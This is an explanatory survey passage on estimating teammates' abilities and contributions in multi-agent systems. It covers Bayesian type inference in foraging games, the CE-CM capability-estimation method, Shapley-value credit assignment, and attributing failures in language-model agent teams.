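$$P(h\mid a)=\frac{P(a\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(a\mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

The difficult term is $P(a\mid h)$, the probability that an agent with ability $h$ would do $a$, because estimating it also requires a theory of how the agent chooses. The agent must also take its own abilities into account when choosing. A partner who wrongly believes she can't lift the box will leave it just as reliably as one who can't, so strictly speaking, her choices show what she thinks she can do.

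### A choice among three items

Suppose a foraging agent sees items of level 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The observer doesn't know the agent's level and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The observer does know the agent's type: it heads for the highest-level item below its own level, or for the highest-level item if none is below.

| Agent's level | Prior probability | Item it heads for |
|---|---|---|
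| Up to 0.2 | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Above 0.6 | 40% | 0.6 |

If the agent heads for the 0.4 item, its level must be between 0.4 and 0.6. If it heads for the 0.6 item, it could be one of the strongest agents, which can collect the item alone, or one of the weakest, which need help with it. Its level is then above 0.6 with probability 2/3 and at most 0.2 with probability 1/3. Summarising this as a single average would give about 0.57, a level that an agent making this choice cannot have.

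Now suppose the observer is also unsure of the agent's type. The agent may be sensitive to levels, as above, or it may simply take the furthest item, and the two types are initially equally likely. The agent heads for the 0.4 item, which happens to be the furthest. An agent of the "furthest" type would always do this, whereas a level-sensitive one would do it only 20% of the time. The probability of the "furthest" type therefore rises from 50% to 83%. The probability that the agent's level lies between 0.4 and 0.6 rises only from 20% to 33%, because most of the probability now belongs to a type whose choices don't depend on its level.

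We can learn much more from a second choice if the two types would choose differently. Suppose the agent next sees a 0.3 item nearby and a 0.7 item further away. If it goes for the nearby item, it can't be the "furthest" type, and its level must be between 0.4 and 0.6. If it goes for the distant item, it must be the "furthest" type, since a level-sensitive agent in that range would have gone for the 0.3 item. The probability that its level is in that range then falls back to 20%, and we have learned nothing about its level from either choice.

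In practice the observer sees an agent's individual steps on a grid rather than its choice of target. If two items lie to the north, a step north fits either target, so the agent's steps distinguish the two only where the routes diverge. Albrecht and Stone also allow for random moves. They add 0.01 to the probability of each of the five actions and rescale, so that a planned step has a probability of about 96% and any other action about 1%. One step off the route that a hypothesis predicts therefore divides its odds by 101 relative to a rival hypothesis that predicted the step.

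### Types with adjustable parameters

Before Albrecht and Stone's paper, observers who used types usually treated each type as a black box that mapped a history to action probabilities. An observer who wanted to consider several skill levels had to keep a separate copy of the type for each level. Three parameters with ten possible values each would require 1,000 copies. Albrecht and Stone instead let each type contain continuous parameters, which the observer estimates while also working out which type is correct.

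Their foraging types have three parameters: the agent's level, and the radius and angle of its field of view. The field of view matters because an agent may ignore an item it hasn't seen. An agent that heads for the 0.2 item in the example may have a level between 0.2 and 0.4, or it may be stronger and facing away from the other two items. The other two types are "followers", which pick another agent and head for the item they expect it to choose. A follower's route may reveal more about its beliefs about the other agent than about its own level.

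For each type $\theta$ the observer keeps one current estimate of the parameters, $p^t$. After seeing action $a^{t-1}$, the observer first revises the estimates and then updates the probability of every type:

$$P(\theta\mid H^t)\;\propto\;P(a^{t-1}\mid H^{t-1},\theta,p^t)\;P(\theta\mid H^{t-1}).$$

Here $H^t$ is the history up to time $t$. The formula approximates Bayes' rule by using a single best guess for the parameters instead of averaging over all their possible values. If the current guess made the observed action impossible, the true type would drop to probability zero and could never recover, even if the observer later found the right parameters. Albrecht and Stone therefore give every action at least a small probability.

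They tried three ways to revise the estimates. All three use the function $f(p)$, the probability that an agent of that type with parameters $p$ would have taken the latest action.

Approximate gradient ascent calculates $f$ at five evenly spaced values of a parameter, fits a fourth-degree polynomial to the results, and moves the estimate in the direction that makes the latest action more probable. Earlier actions affect the update only through the current estimate, so a single unusual action can make the estimate much less accurate.

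Approximate Bayesian updating retains more information because the observer keeps a probability distribution over the parameter's values. This distribution is also a fourth-degree polynomial, and the observer updates it by multiplying it by the polynomial fitted to $f$. Since the product has a higher degree, the observer fits a new fourth-degree polynomial to it and rescales the result. The estimate is the average of ten random draws from this distribution. If the distribution has two peaks, like the one for the agent that chose the 0.6 item, the average can fall between them, where the probability is low.

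Exact global optimisation searches for the parameters that maximise the product of the probabilities of all the actions so far, without approximating $f$. Evaluating each candidate takes a pass through the whole history, so the search tries only a few promising ones, ten per update in the main experiments. It considers the three parameters together, so it can find combinations such as "strong but short-sighted", whereas the two polynomial methods estimated each parameter separately in the experiments.

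Albrecht and Stone tested these methods on 500 randomly generated games in each of two worlds. The small world was a 10×10 grid with two agents, five items and a limit of 100 steps. The large one was a 15×15 grid with three agents, ten items and a limit of 150 steps. The observer played as one of the agents and planned its moves using its current beliefs about the others. For comparison, one version of the observer had the correct parameters for each partner's true type and random ones for the wrong types, while another had random parameters for every type and never revised them.

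The version with correct parameters collected every item in 98% of the small games, compared with 71% for the version with random parameters. In the large world, they did so in 79% and 41% of games. Among the games they finished, the two versions differed by fewer than ten steps on average. The version with random parameters finished fewer games because it sometimes got stuck in a loop. For instance, it might keep waiting beside a heavy item for a partner that never came, without seeing anything that would correct its expectation.

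Learning the parameters during the game improved completion, with global optimisation doing best and gradient ascent worst. Revising the estimates for only one type at each step worked about as well as revising them for all four, and took a quarter of the computation.

The methods were much less successful at identifying the partner's type. The table gives the average probability that the observer assigned to the true type at the end of a game in the small world.

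| How the observer set the parameters | Final probability of the true type |
|---|---|
| Correct for the true type | 0.975 |
| Global optimisation, 50 candidates per update | 0.574 |
| Global optimisation, 10 candidates per update | 0.482 |
| Approximate Bayesian updating | 0.401 |
| Random, never revised | 0.314 |
| Approximate gradient ascent | 0.313 |

Assigning equal probability to the four types would give 0.25. By the end of a game, every method had put over 90% of the probability on a single type, on average, so the low averages reflect many games in which the observer was confident and wrong, rather than unsure. The true type was always one of the four under consideration, which an observer can't count on outside an experiment.

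The worked example suggests how this happens. Suppose the agent is level-sensitive with a level of 0.9, but the observer's estimate for that type is 0.5. The agent heads for the 0.6 item, whereas the type with a level of 0.5 would have gone for the 0.4 item. The true type loses almost all its probability because the parameter estimate is wrong, and a few more such steps make its probability negligible. Albrecht and Stone note that the classical theorem on beliefs converging to the truth doesn't cover a method that keeps changing its estimates in this way.

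Good teamwork also didn't reliably show that the observer had judged ability correctly. Approximate Bayesian updating had a lower average error in its parameter estimates than global optimisation, but it completed fewer games because global optimisation more often found the right combination of values. Global optimisation seemed to treat an agent's level as less relevant than its field of view. Someone who wants a list of abilities should therefore check the estimates directly rather than rely on the completion rate.

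### From types to lists of abilities

Sorting partners into types has another weakness, even when the observer picks the right type. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a pet-boarding shop. The owner has two ways of looking after cats. The first pleases 600 of 1,000 customers and the second pleases 500 of 1,000, so she uses the first for all cats. But when she looks at kittens and adult cats separately, the second does better with both.

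This can happen if she mostly used the first approach on the animals that are easier to please. Suppose she tried it on 800 kittens and 200 adults, and pleased the owners of 560 kittens and 40 adults. She tried the second on 200 kittens and 800 adults, and pleased the owners of 160 kittens and 340 adults. The totals are 600 and 500, as before, but the second approach succeeds more often with both kittens (80% versus 70%) and adults (42.5% versus 20%). Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't help. Xing and colleagues correct the problem by reweighting the training data, which requires knowing which individuals the data came from.

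A robot can avoid types altogether by estimating the abilities of its particular partner. *Online Human Capability Estimation Through Reinforcement Learning and Interaction* (Sun, Cohn and Leonetti, 2023) does this for service robots whose users may not be fully able-bodied, so that the robot can decide how much support to give. *Probabilistic Inference of Human Capabilities from Passive Observations* (Tisnikar, Canal and Leonetti, 2024) introduced CAMO (Capability Modelling from Observations), which estimates continuous physical quantities from observations of a person handling objects. It simulates what a person with a guessed set of values would do and compares the simulation with the observed person's behaviour.

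CE-CM (Capability Estimation via Contextual Models), which Tisnikar and colleagues published in July 2026, applies the same loop to yes-or-no abilities that carry over from one task to the next. Here the robot takes part in the work instead of just watching. A planning program works out how a partner with any given set of abilities would behave, so CE-CM needs no library of partner types and no training on a population of partners.

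An action has no effect if the agent lacks the ability it requires, so the planner never relies on such actions and builds the joint plan around the missing ability. A limited partner's plan differs from an able partner's in ways that a robot can see, such as who fetches the plate and who waits.

After each task, the robot takes the following steps:

1. It draws 500 capability vectors at random from a prior distribution.
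2. For each vector $c$, it plans how the team would have done the task if the partner had exactly those abilities. This gives a simulated trajectory $\tau_c$.
3. It calculates the distance $L(\tau_c,\tau_{obs})$ between the simulated trajectory and the one it observed.
4. It keeps the vector if the distance is below a threshold $\varepsilon$, and otherwise discards it.
5. For each ability, it calculates the share of all the vectors kept so far that include it. If the share is over half, the ability goes on the list.

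The robot then uses this list to plan the next task for both agents. It carries out only its own part of the plan and uses the rest to anticipate what its partner will do.

In a household simulation, where a state is a set of true-or-false facts, the distance between two states is the Jaccard distance, which is the share of facts true in at least one state that are not true in both. Suppose the partner and the plate are in the kitchen and the blanket is on the couch, but the simulation has the blanket on the bed. Two of the four facts hold in only one state, so the distance is 0.5. The threshold in the household simulation was 0.24. For states made of numbers, CE-CM uses cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, with a threshold of 0.03.

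Statisticians call this approach approximate Bayesian computation. It tests whether each hypothesis can produce a trajectory similar to the observed one, because calculating the probability of the observed trajectory under each hypothesis would be impractical here.

The approximation overstates a partner's abilities when the partner has had no opportunity to use them. In the household simulation, the prior gives each ability an 80% chance of being present. An ability that no task tests therefore stays in about 80% of the vectors the robot keeps, and it goes on the list without any evidence. The robot could avoid this error by reporting each ability's share of the kept vectors beside its starting share under the prior.

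The published algorithm also pools the vectors from different tasks rather than combining their evidence. Suppose the first task involves no lifting, and the robot keeps 400 vectors, 320 of which include the ability to lift. In the second task, the partner's behaviour makes sense only if she can't lift, and the robot keeps 20 vectors, none of which include that ability. The pooled share is 320 out of 420, or 76%, so lifting stays on the list of her abilities. Bayes' rule would have removed it, since a hypothesis has to explain both tasks. Tasks that reveal little also count for more in the pool, because they tend to fit many vectors.

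### Results in a simulated flat and kitchen

The household simulation, TidyUP, has 20 capabilities, made up of four actions (moving there, picking up, putting down and washing) in each of five rooms. Tisnikar and colleagues simulated one partner who could go anywhere but handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom, and another who could do everything except put things down in the bedroom and living room. Each of 20 runs consisted of five tasks.

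They measured error by Hamming distance, the share of entries on which the inferred vector differs from the true one. A distance of 0.1 means two wrong entries out of 20. Missed and overstated capabilities count equally, so the same 0.1 could mean that the robot does too much itself or that it leaves its partner jobs she can't do.

For both partners, the error fell to nearly zero within five tasks. A robot that assumed the partner could do everything never improved. A robot that credited her only with what it had seen her do successfully improved more slowly, because it had to wait for her to use each ability. CE-CM can also learn from tasks in which the partner doesn't use an ability, as long as a partner who had that ability would have used it.

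The method's success is a little surprising given how few vectors it tries. The more limited partner can't pick up or put down objects in three of the rooms, so she lacks six abilities. A random draw from the prior would lack all six only about once in 15,600 tries, and the robot makes 2,500 draws over five tasks. In most runs, therefore, it can't have drawn her exact vector and must have put the answer together entry by entry from vectors that were only partly right.

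The cost settings in TidyUP help explain why five tasks were enough. Handling plates and bowls costs the human 1 unit and the robot 4, while handling the blanket costs each of them 1. A partner who leaves a plate to the robot is either unable to handle it or wasting the team's effort, and the model assumes that she doesn't waste effort. The robot learns little if she leaves the blanket, because an able partner could do the same at no extra cost to the team. The inference depends on the costs being accurate. If she hates washing-up and the costs don't reflect it, the robot will wrongly infer that she can't handle the dishes.

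In the simulation, the partner could override the robot's actions when they conflicted with her plan. At first she overrode about 75% of its actions. After five tasks, the more able partner overrode fewer than 30%, and the more limited one fewer than 5%. The limited partner probably became more predictable because her restrictions left fewer sensible ways to divide the work.

This explanation fits the results from Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players chop ingredients, put them on plates and deliver dishes. Tisnikar and colleagues used three kitchens, three recipes and ten capabilities, such as chopping or handling onions. There are usually many good ways to make a dish, and small differences in ability can change which looks best. Over 20 runs with each of three kinds of simulated partner, CE-CM's error after five tasks was 0.18 to 0.20, or about two wrong entries out of ten. When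 a partner's restrictions changed after five tasks, the estimate adjusted and the error fell to about 0.1.

The robot assigned its partner far fewer impossible actions than a robot that assumed she could do everything, and the improvement held for combinations of kitchen and recipe it hadn't seen. But two of the three partners had to correct it about as often as before. A robot that knows its partner can chop still doesn't know whether she will chop now or fetch a plate first.

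Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, estimate what the partner is doing at the moment. Their language-model agent also works in Overcooked kitchens. It keeps a probability for each "skill" that its partner may be carrying out, and updates it from the partner's visible steps:

$$b_t(\psi)\;\propto\;b_{t'}(\psi)\prod_{l=t'+1}^{t}\pi(a_l\mid\psi).$$

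Here $b_{t'}(\psi)$ is the starting probability of skill $\psi$, and $\pi(a_l\mid\psi)$ is the probability that someone carrying out $\psi$ takes step $a_l$. When the partner's recent steps are too improbable under the agent's best guess, the agent can drop its own job and plan again.

"Skill" here means a routine in progress, such as delivering a dish, rather than a lasting ability. To set the starting probabilities, the agent counts the routines its partner appears to have completed and adds one to each count so that no probability starts at zero. A partner who has never delivered a dish therefore has a low starting probability of delivering one, whether she can't do it or has never needed to. This estimate is reasonable for predicting her next move, but it doesn't show what she is capable of. The agent also has to use its own way of carrying out each routine as a model of its partner's.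 If a limitation makes her move differently, the agent may infer that she is doing a different routine.

### Human players and CE-CM-Div

CE-CM compares the observed behaviour with one simulated trajectory per capability vector, which works if the partner plans as the simulator does. To test the method with people, Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 15 participants who each played 15 rounds of Overcooked with an assistant called Robbie. The researchers imposed one of the three sets of restrictions in each round, so they knew the player's actual capabilities. They collected 225 trajectories, 75 for each set. The screen listed the player's restrictions and Robbie's next action, which the player could override.

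The participants often played differently from the planner even when it had the correct capability vector. Nearly everyone used the same strategy in some combinations of kitchen and recipe, but strategies varied widely in others. CE-CM typically kept fewer than ten of its sampled vectors per task and often had nothing to update its estimate with.

CE-CM-Div, their extension of the method, generates up to 50 different trajectories for each capability vector and keeps the vector if at least one comes close enough to what the person did:

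$$\min_{\tau\in\Delta_c}L(\tau,\tau_{obs})\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta_c$ is the set of trajectories for vector $c$. To qualify for the set, a trajectory must differ from the others in at least 35% of the states it visits. With this change, the method had accumulated between 120 and 175 accepted vectors after five tasks.

The table gives the Hamming distances for the human players. The last column gives the error if the observer assumes that the player can do everything. This error isn't from the study itself but follows from its list of ten capabilities.

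| Player's restriction | CE-CM | CE-CM-Div | Assume full ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Cannot chop or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Cannot handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The range in the middle row depends on whether a player who can't chop also counts as unable to use the two knives. CE-CM-Div is clearly better than CE-CM, whose error of 0.75 is worse than the 0.5 expected from coin tosses. But it scores about the same as an observer who has learned nothing about the player and assumes full ability. The two lists could still differ in usefulness, because CE-CM-Div may identify some restrictions correctly while wrongly adding others, and assuming full ability never identifies any. Hamming distance can't show this difference, but separate counts of missed and overstated capabilities would show whether the method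 had learned anything a robot could use.

There is reason to expect weak results from a comparison with many trajectories. Suppose an able partner carries the heavy box nine times out of ten and takes the cushion the other time, while one who can't lift the box always takes the cushion. If a partner takes the cushion, the odds that she is unable should rise by a factor of 10. CE-CM predicts only the able partner's favourite plan, so it rejects the hypothesis that she is able after a single choice. CE-CM-Div includes both plans among those of an able partner, so it keeps both hypotheses and leaves the odds unchanged.

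The problem grows with the size of the set. A fully able partner can do everything a limited one can, so if the set contained every possible plan, the observer would never rule out full ability. Successes would still rule out hypotheses in which the partner lacked the necessary abilities, but avoidance would no longer count as evidence. Requiring the trajectories to differ more makes the set smaller. Tisnikar and colleagues found that a moderate requirement worked best, since a lax one failed to capture the variety in people's play and a very strict one discarded useful trajectories.

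A better rule might weight each trajectory by how likely the partner is to choose it, which would recover the factor of 10 in the example. The observer would then need to know the partner's preferences, at least roughly. Tisnikar and colleagues suggest modelling capabilities and preferences jointly in future work. This will be difficult because behaviour alone can't in general separate the two. Generating many trajectories also takes much more computing time.

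### What the observer must already know

CE-CM assumes that both agents share a goal that the robot knows. *Beyond Goal Recognition* (Mantik, Dann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that suggests much depends on this assumption, although its observer assumes an ability and infers the goal, rather than the reverse. An agent wants one of two gems. Each gem has a short route past monsters and a longer, safe one. A low-ability agent gets past a monster half the time and a high-ability agent about 90% of the time, so the two prefer different routes to the same gem. The observer watches the agent for part of the way and estimates which gem it wants.

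| True ability | Observer's assumption | Average probability of the correct gem |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low ability | 0.895 |
| Low | High ability | 0.237 |
| High | High ability | 0.638 |
| High | Low ability | 0.296 |

An observer with the wrong assumption about an agent's ability usually favours the wrong gem. Conversely, a robot that is wrong about its partner's goal can attribute a detour to inability when the partner was just going somewhere else.

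Mantik and colleagues' solution is to estimate goal and ability together. This worked well for the low-ability agent, giving the correct pair a probability of 0.786. For the high-ability agent, the correct pair was still the most probable of the four, but at only 0.392. Summed over both abilities, the probability of the correct gem was 0.498, which is no better than chance and worse than the 0.638 from the observer who had assumed the right ability. Estimating more unknowns protects against a wrong assumption, but the observer must then infer more from the same few steps.

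CE-CM also assumes that actions have deterministic effects. No capability vector describes a partner who drops one plate in five, and such a partner may plan differently from both one who never drops plates and one who can't pick them up. Mantik and colleagues instead treat ability as a probability of success. They use the Elo formula from chess ratings, which is the item response formula on a different scale. Under this formula, an agent whose ability is 400 points above an action's difficulty succeeds 91% of the time.

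They tested this in a crafting game. An agent can make an axe, worth 1 point, in two crafting steps, or a bridge, worth 0.7, in one. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the axe earns 0.25 points on average and the bridge 0.35, ignoring the small rewards for gathering materials. If the chance is 91%, the axe earns 0.83 and the bridge 0.64. So an agent that knows its own ability should choose the bridge if it is clumsy and the axe if it is skilled.

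The observer identified the skilled agents with near certainty within 30 steps. It misclassified the clumsy agents as skilled for roughly the first 20 steps, but ended with a probability of about 0.7 that they were clumsy. Both kinds of agent start by gathering wood, so the observer could not tell them apart until their plans diverged. Stopping the observation early would have overstated the clumsy agents' abilities.

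Finally, CE-CM assumes that the partner knows both her own abilities and the robot's, and can override any robot action that doesn't fit her plan. The observed trajectory therefore always follows a plan suited to her real abilities. A new human partner doesn't know what the robot can do. She might carry a box because she thinks the robot can't, or leave it because she thinks the robot is stronger than it is. She may also go along with a poor move by the robot out of politeness or inattention, and the trajectory then reflects the robot's mistakes as well as her abilities.

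Finally, CE-CM handles only two agents at a time. Joint planning considers every combination of the agents' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with team size. With the eleven actions available in the Overcooked experiments, two agents have up to 121 combinations at each step, and five would have up to about 161,000. Tisnikar and colleagues suggest splitting the planning problem into parts or assigning roles, but they haven't tested either.

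## Working out which agent produced a joint result

In CE-CM, the robot already knows its own abilities, so it has only one other set to estimate. An outside observer of two unfamiliar agents has to estimate both sets, which is harder. When an item disappears from the grid, one agent may have been strong enough to remove it alone, the two may have needed each other, or a third may have helped without appearing in the log. Failures are ambiguous too, because a teammate can get in a capable agent's way.

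### Bounds from two foraging agents

Suppose agent A collects an item of level 0.3 alone and fails to collect one of level 0.5 alone. Its level $a$ is therefore at least 0.3 and below 0.5. A then works with agent B, whose level is $b$. Together they collect an item of level 0.8 and fail at one of level 0.9, so $0.8 \le a+b < 0.9$. Combining the two results gives

$$b \ge 0.8-a > 0.3, \qquad b < 0.9-a \le 0.6.$$

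B's level must lie between 0.3 and 0.6, although nobody has seen B act alone. Without A's solo attempts, the joint results would bound only the sum of the two levels, and B's level could be anything from 0 to just under 0.9. Further solo trials of A can also narrow the range for B. For example, if A collects an item of level 0.45 alone, B's level must be below 0.45.

These bounds depend on a complete log. Suppose a third agent of level 0.2 also helped load the 0.8 item but is missing from the log. A and B then had to supply only 0.6 between them, so the lower limit on B's level falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

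Bad timing or blocking can make agents look weaker than they are. If B chose "load" one step later than A at the 0.9 item, the item would have stayed where it was however strong they were. An observer who counted this as a joint failure would wrongly cap B's level at 0.6. B might also keep A from reaching a 0.3 item by standing in the only free cell beside it. Before using a failure as a bound, the observer should check that every agent was next to the item and loading in the same step.

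### Solo trials and partner swaps

A solo trial is the simplest remedy when possible. It works only if the agent acts alone much as it does with others, and if one agent can attempt the task at all. Two people can carry a sofa down a staircase, but an observer would learn little about how well one of them carries her end by watching her try to move it alone.

Swapping partners avoids the need for solo trials. If A and B collect an item that A and C cannot, B's level is higher than C's, whatever A's level is. If all three pairs work together, the observer can calculate each agent's level from the sums:

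$$a=\frac{(a+b)+(a+c)-(b+c)}{2}.$$

Suppose the sum for A and B is between 0.8 and 0.9, the sum for A and C between 0.7 and 0.8, and the sum for B and C between 0.5 and 0.6. A's level is then between 0.45 and 0.6. Two agents who only work with each other can't provide this information, however many items they collect.

The choice of pairs also matters. If every team consists of one robot and one person, adding 0.1 to every robot's level and subtracting 0.1 from every person's leaves all the sums unchanged. The observer can rank the robots but can't tell how much of the work they do. Pairing two robots that have both worked with the same person would let the observer work out how much each contributes.

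This arithmetic assumes that levels can be added and that an agent's behaviour doesn't depend on its partner. In foraging, levels add by definition. But an agent trained with one partner may coordinate badly with a stranger, and the observer would then mistake poor coordination for a low level.

### Replacing an agent by a default

In a simulation, the observer can also ask what the team would have achieved if one agent had done nothing. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, apply this idea to agents that learn by reinforcement in teams. At each step they copy the simulation once per agent. In agent $i$'s copy, everyone takes their chosen action except $i$, which stays idle. The agent's importance is the average loss of reward:

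$$I_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r^t-r^t_{-i}\right),$$

where $r^t$ is the team's reward at step $t$ and $r^t_{-i}$ is the reward with $i$ idle. The method is cheap because a team of ten needs only eleven versions of each step. Mahjoub and colleagues report that the results correlate strongly with a much more expensive measure, the Shapley value, in level-based foraging and a warehouse game.

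The method has trouble with agents that can replace each other. If A and B can each collect an item alone but both load it, the team would lose nothing if either were idle, so both get zero credit. If collecting the item takes both agents, each gets full credit, and the credit adds up to two items when the team has collected one. The formula also compares rewards only within a single step, so an agent that opened a door ten steps before the team collected its reward gets no credit for opening it.

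The choice of default actions for a missing agent also affects the result. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, tried three options: a randomly chosen teammate's actions, random actions, and no action. According to Mahjoub and colleagues, taking no action gave the best approximation to the true Shapley value. An idle agent still differs slightly from an absent one because it occupies a cell and may block a teammate.

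### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, in random order, and that each is credited with the increase in the team's result when it arrives. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If $N$ is the set of $n$ agents and $v(S)$ is the result that a subset $S$ would achieve, then

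$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right].$$

With two agents there are only two orders, so A's value is

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\,v(A)+\tfrac12\left[v(AB)-v(B)\right].$$

Suppose A's level is 0.4 and B's is 0.45, which fits the earlier bounds. The grid holds three items, each worth one point.

| Item's level | A alone | B alone | Both | A's Shapley value | B's Shapley value |
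|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.42 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a team's total among its agents that has these four properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable agents get equal shares, an agent that never affects the result gets nothing, and an agent's share for combined tasks is the sum of its shares for each task.

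Calculating an agent's contribution exactly requires the result for every subset of the team, which means 1,024 subsets for ten agents. Heuillet and colleagues instead draw random subsets, run each one with and without the agent, and average the differences.

### Why contribution is not ability

In the table, A gets 0.5 for the 0.3 item, which either agent could collect alone, and 0.5 for the 0.8 item, which neither could. An observer who saw only the Shapley values couldn't tell which item A can collect alone. The columns of raw results show this directly, so they are the part to keep when listing capabilities.

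An agent's share also depends on its partners. If A's partner on the 0.8 item had a level of 0.9, A's share of that item would be zero, even though A's own level would be the same. Obstruction can also hide ability. If A and B would each collect three items alone but only two in total when together, because they keep blocking the same corridor, each has a Shapley value of 1.

The payoff may include things other than ability. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* subtracts the cost of running each agent before dividing the credit, so an expensive expert may rank below a cheap novice. This ranking is sensible for deciding which agent to call on, but it is weak evidence of which agents could do the job. Heuillet and colleagues add that the value is an average over many runs and can't explain a single run or action.

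For teams of language models, the result without agent A is hard to define. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that removing an agent changes the text that later agents read, which may make them respond differently. The effect also depends on where in the workflow the agent spoke. Their method therefore works from a single run. A language model traces each part of the final answer back through the messages it came from, and the method finds the smallest sets of agents whose contributions were enough to support it.

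In one example, agent B finds the key evidence, C rewrites it as a prompt, and E produces the answer from B's original version. B and E can produce the answer without C, so they each get half the credit and C gets none. On a three-agent medical question-answering task, the method used 85.7% fewer model calls than running every subset of agents, and its rankings agreed fairly well with the exact rankings (a rank correlation of 0.814).

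This accounts well for whose work the team used, but it doesn't show what the other agents could have done. C may have been able to find the evidence if B hadn't found it first. Jiang and colleagues also found cases where an agent that contributed little could still do great damage when it went wrong.

### Finding the agent behind a failure

When a team of language models fails, the mistake may come dozens of messages before the wrong answer. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed, and attribute the failure to the agent that took it. The standard test for this task is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive error.

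In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on these runs. The simplest gives a language model the whole log and asks for the culprit. Another checks the steps in order, and a third repeatedly narrows the search to half of the log. DeFA first builds a graph showing which earlier results each step used. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what they affected, and has a model choose among these steps. The table gives results for four of the methods, all using the language model GLM-5.2.

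| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |

In one run, the team had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten lists. An agent called WebSurfer retrieved the right table at step 12. At step 16, the Assistant left *Demon Slayer* out of the comparison, and the team repeated that error at step 19 by answering five instead of six. DeFA correctly attributed the wrong answer to step 16.

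To list what agents can do, an observer needs to know which step failed as well as which agent was responsible. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an agent may speak many times in a run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. The whole-log method made this error in at least 44.6% of runs. An observer who relied on it might conclude that the Assistant can't write a final answer, when it actually misread a table.

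Other methods have also improved on the early results. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on failures that its developers created or annotated by replaying runs and planting errors. The model beat large commercial models on Who&When by up to 18.18%. However, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that two graph-based methods became worse at identifying the agent responsible on some longer runs, possibly because they miss failures that don't fit the structure they look for.

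Part of the difficulty may be that benchmarks accept only one answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labeled every step of 289 failed runs disagreed on which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. One expert may think a team should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting from code. The paper concludes that language models do better at this task than single-answer benchmarks suggest. If experts disagree this often, a method that matches one expert's label 52.7% of the time may be better than it looks, or it may have learned that expert's preferences. The paper ranks steps by the share of experts who blame them. An observer could do the same and treat only the steps that every expert blames as clear failures by an agent.

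Planting errors makes the origin of each failure more certain. *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark from 2026, replays the start of a successful run exactly and then injects one error, a process that produced 12,326 failures. On 300 of its text runs, DeFA found the right step 80.3% of the time. The whole-log method found it 69.7% of the time, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark, which shows how much the results depend on the test. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so we can't tell from these scores how well the methods would work on a new team.

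Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to diagnosing failures only by reading a log, because a reader can't tell what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. DeFA's judge, for example, considers whether a correction would have saved the run but doesn't try it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to restore the state just before the suspected cause, change only what the agent sees of its history, and let it continue. In foraging, the observer could restore the grid to the moment when B loaded too late and make it load on time. If the item disappears, the timing was at fault and the agents' levels were high enough.

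A run restored from a saved state can differ from the original if the snapshot is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. Five restored copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the failure rate was 20%. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The final grades matched throughout, so comparing outcomes alone would have missed the fault. An observer should therefore replay the run unchanged before attributing a different result to the correction.

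### Supplying or corrupting the prerequisites

An agent late in a chain of work may fail because it received faulty inputs. Evaluators can distinguish this from the agent's own failure by giving it correct inputs. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, did this with 12 models that handle images and text. They divided ten complex tasks into 46 smaller ones and recorded which depended on which. Each model then attempted a task in three conditions: without help, with correct answers to the tasks it depended on, and with wrong answers to them.

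| Kind of task | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with correct prerequisites |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 |

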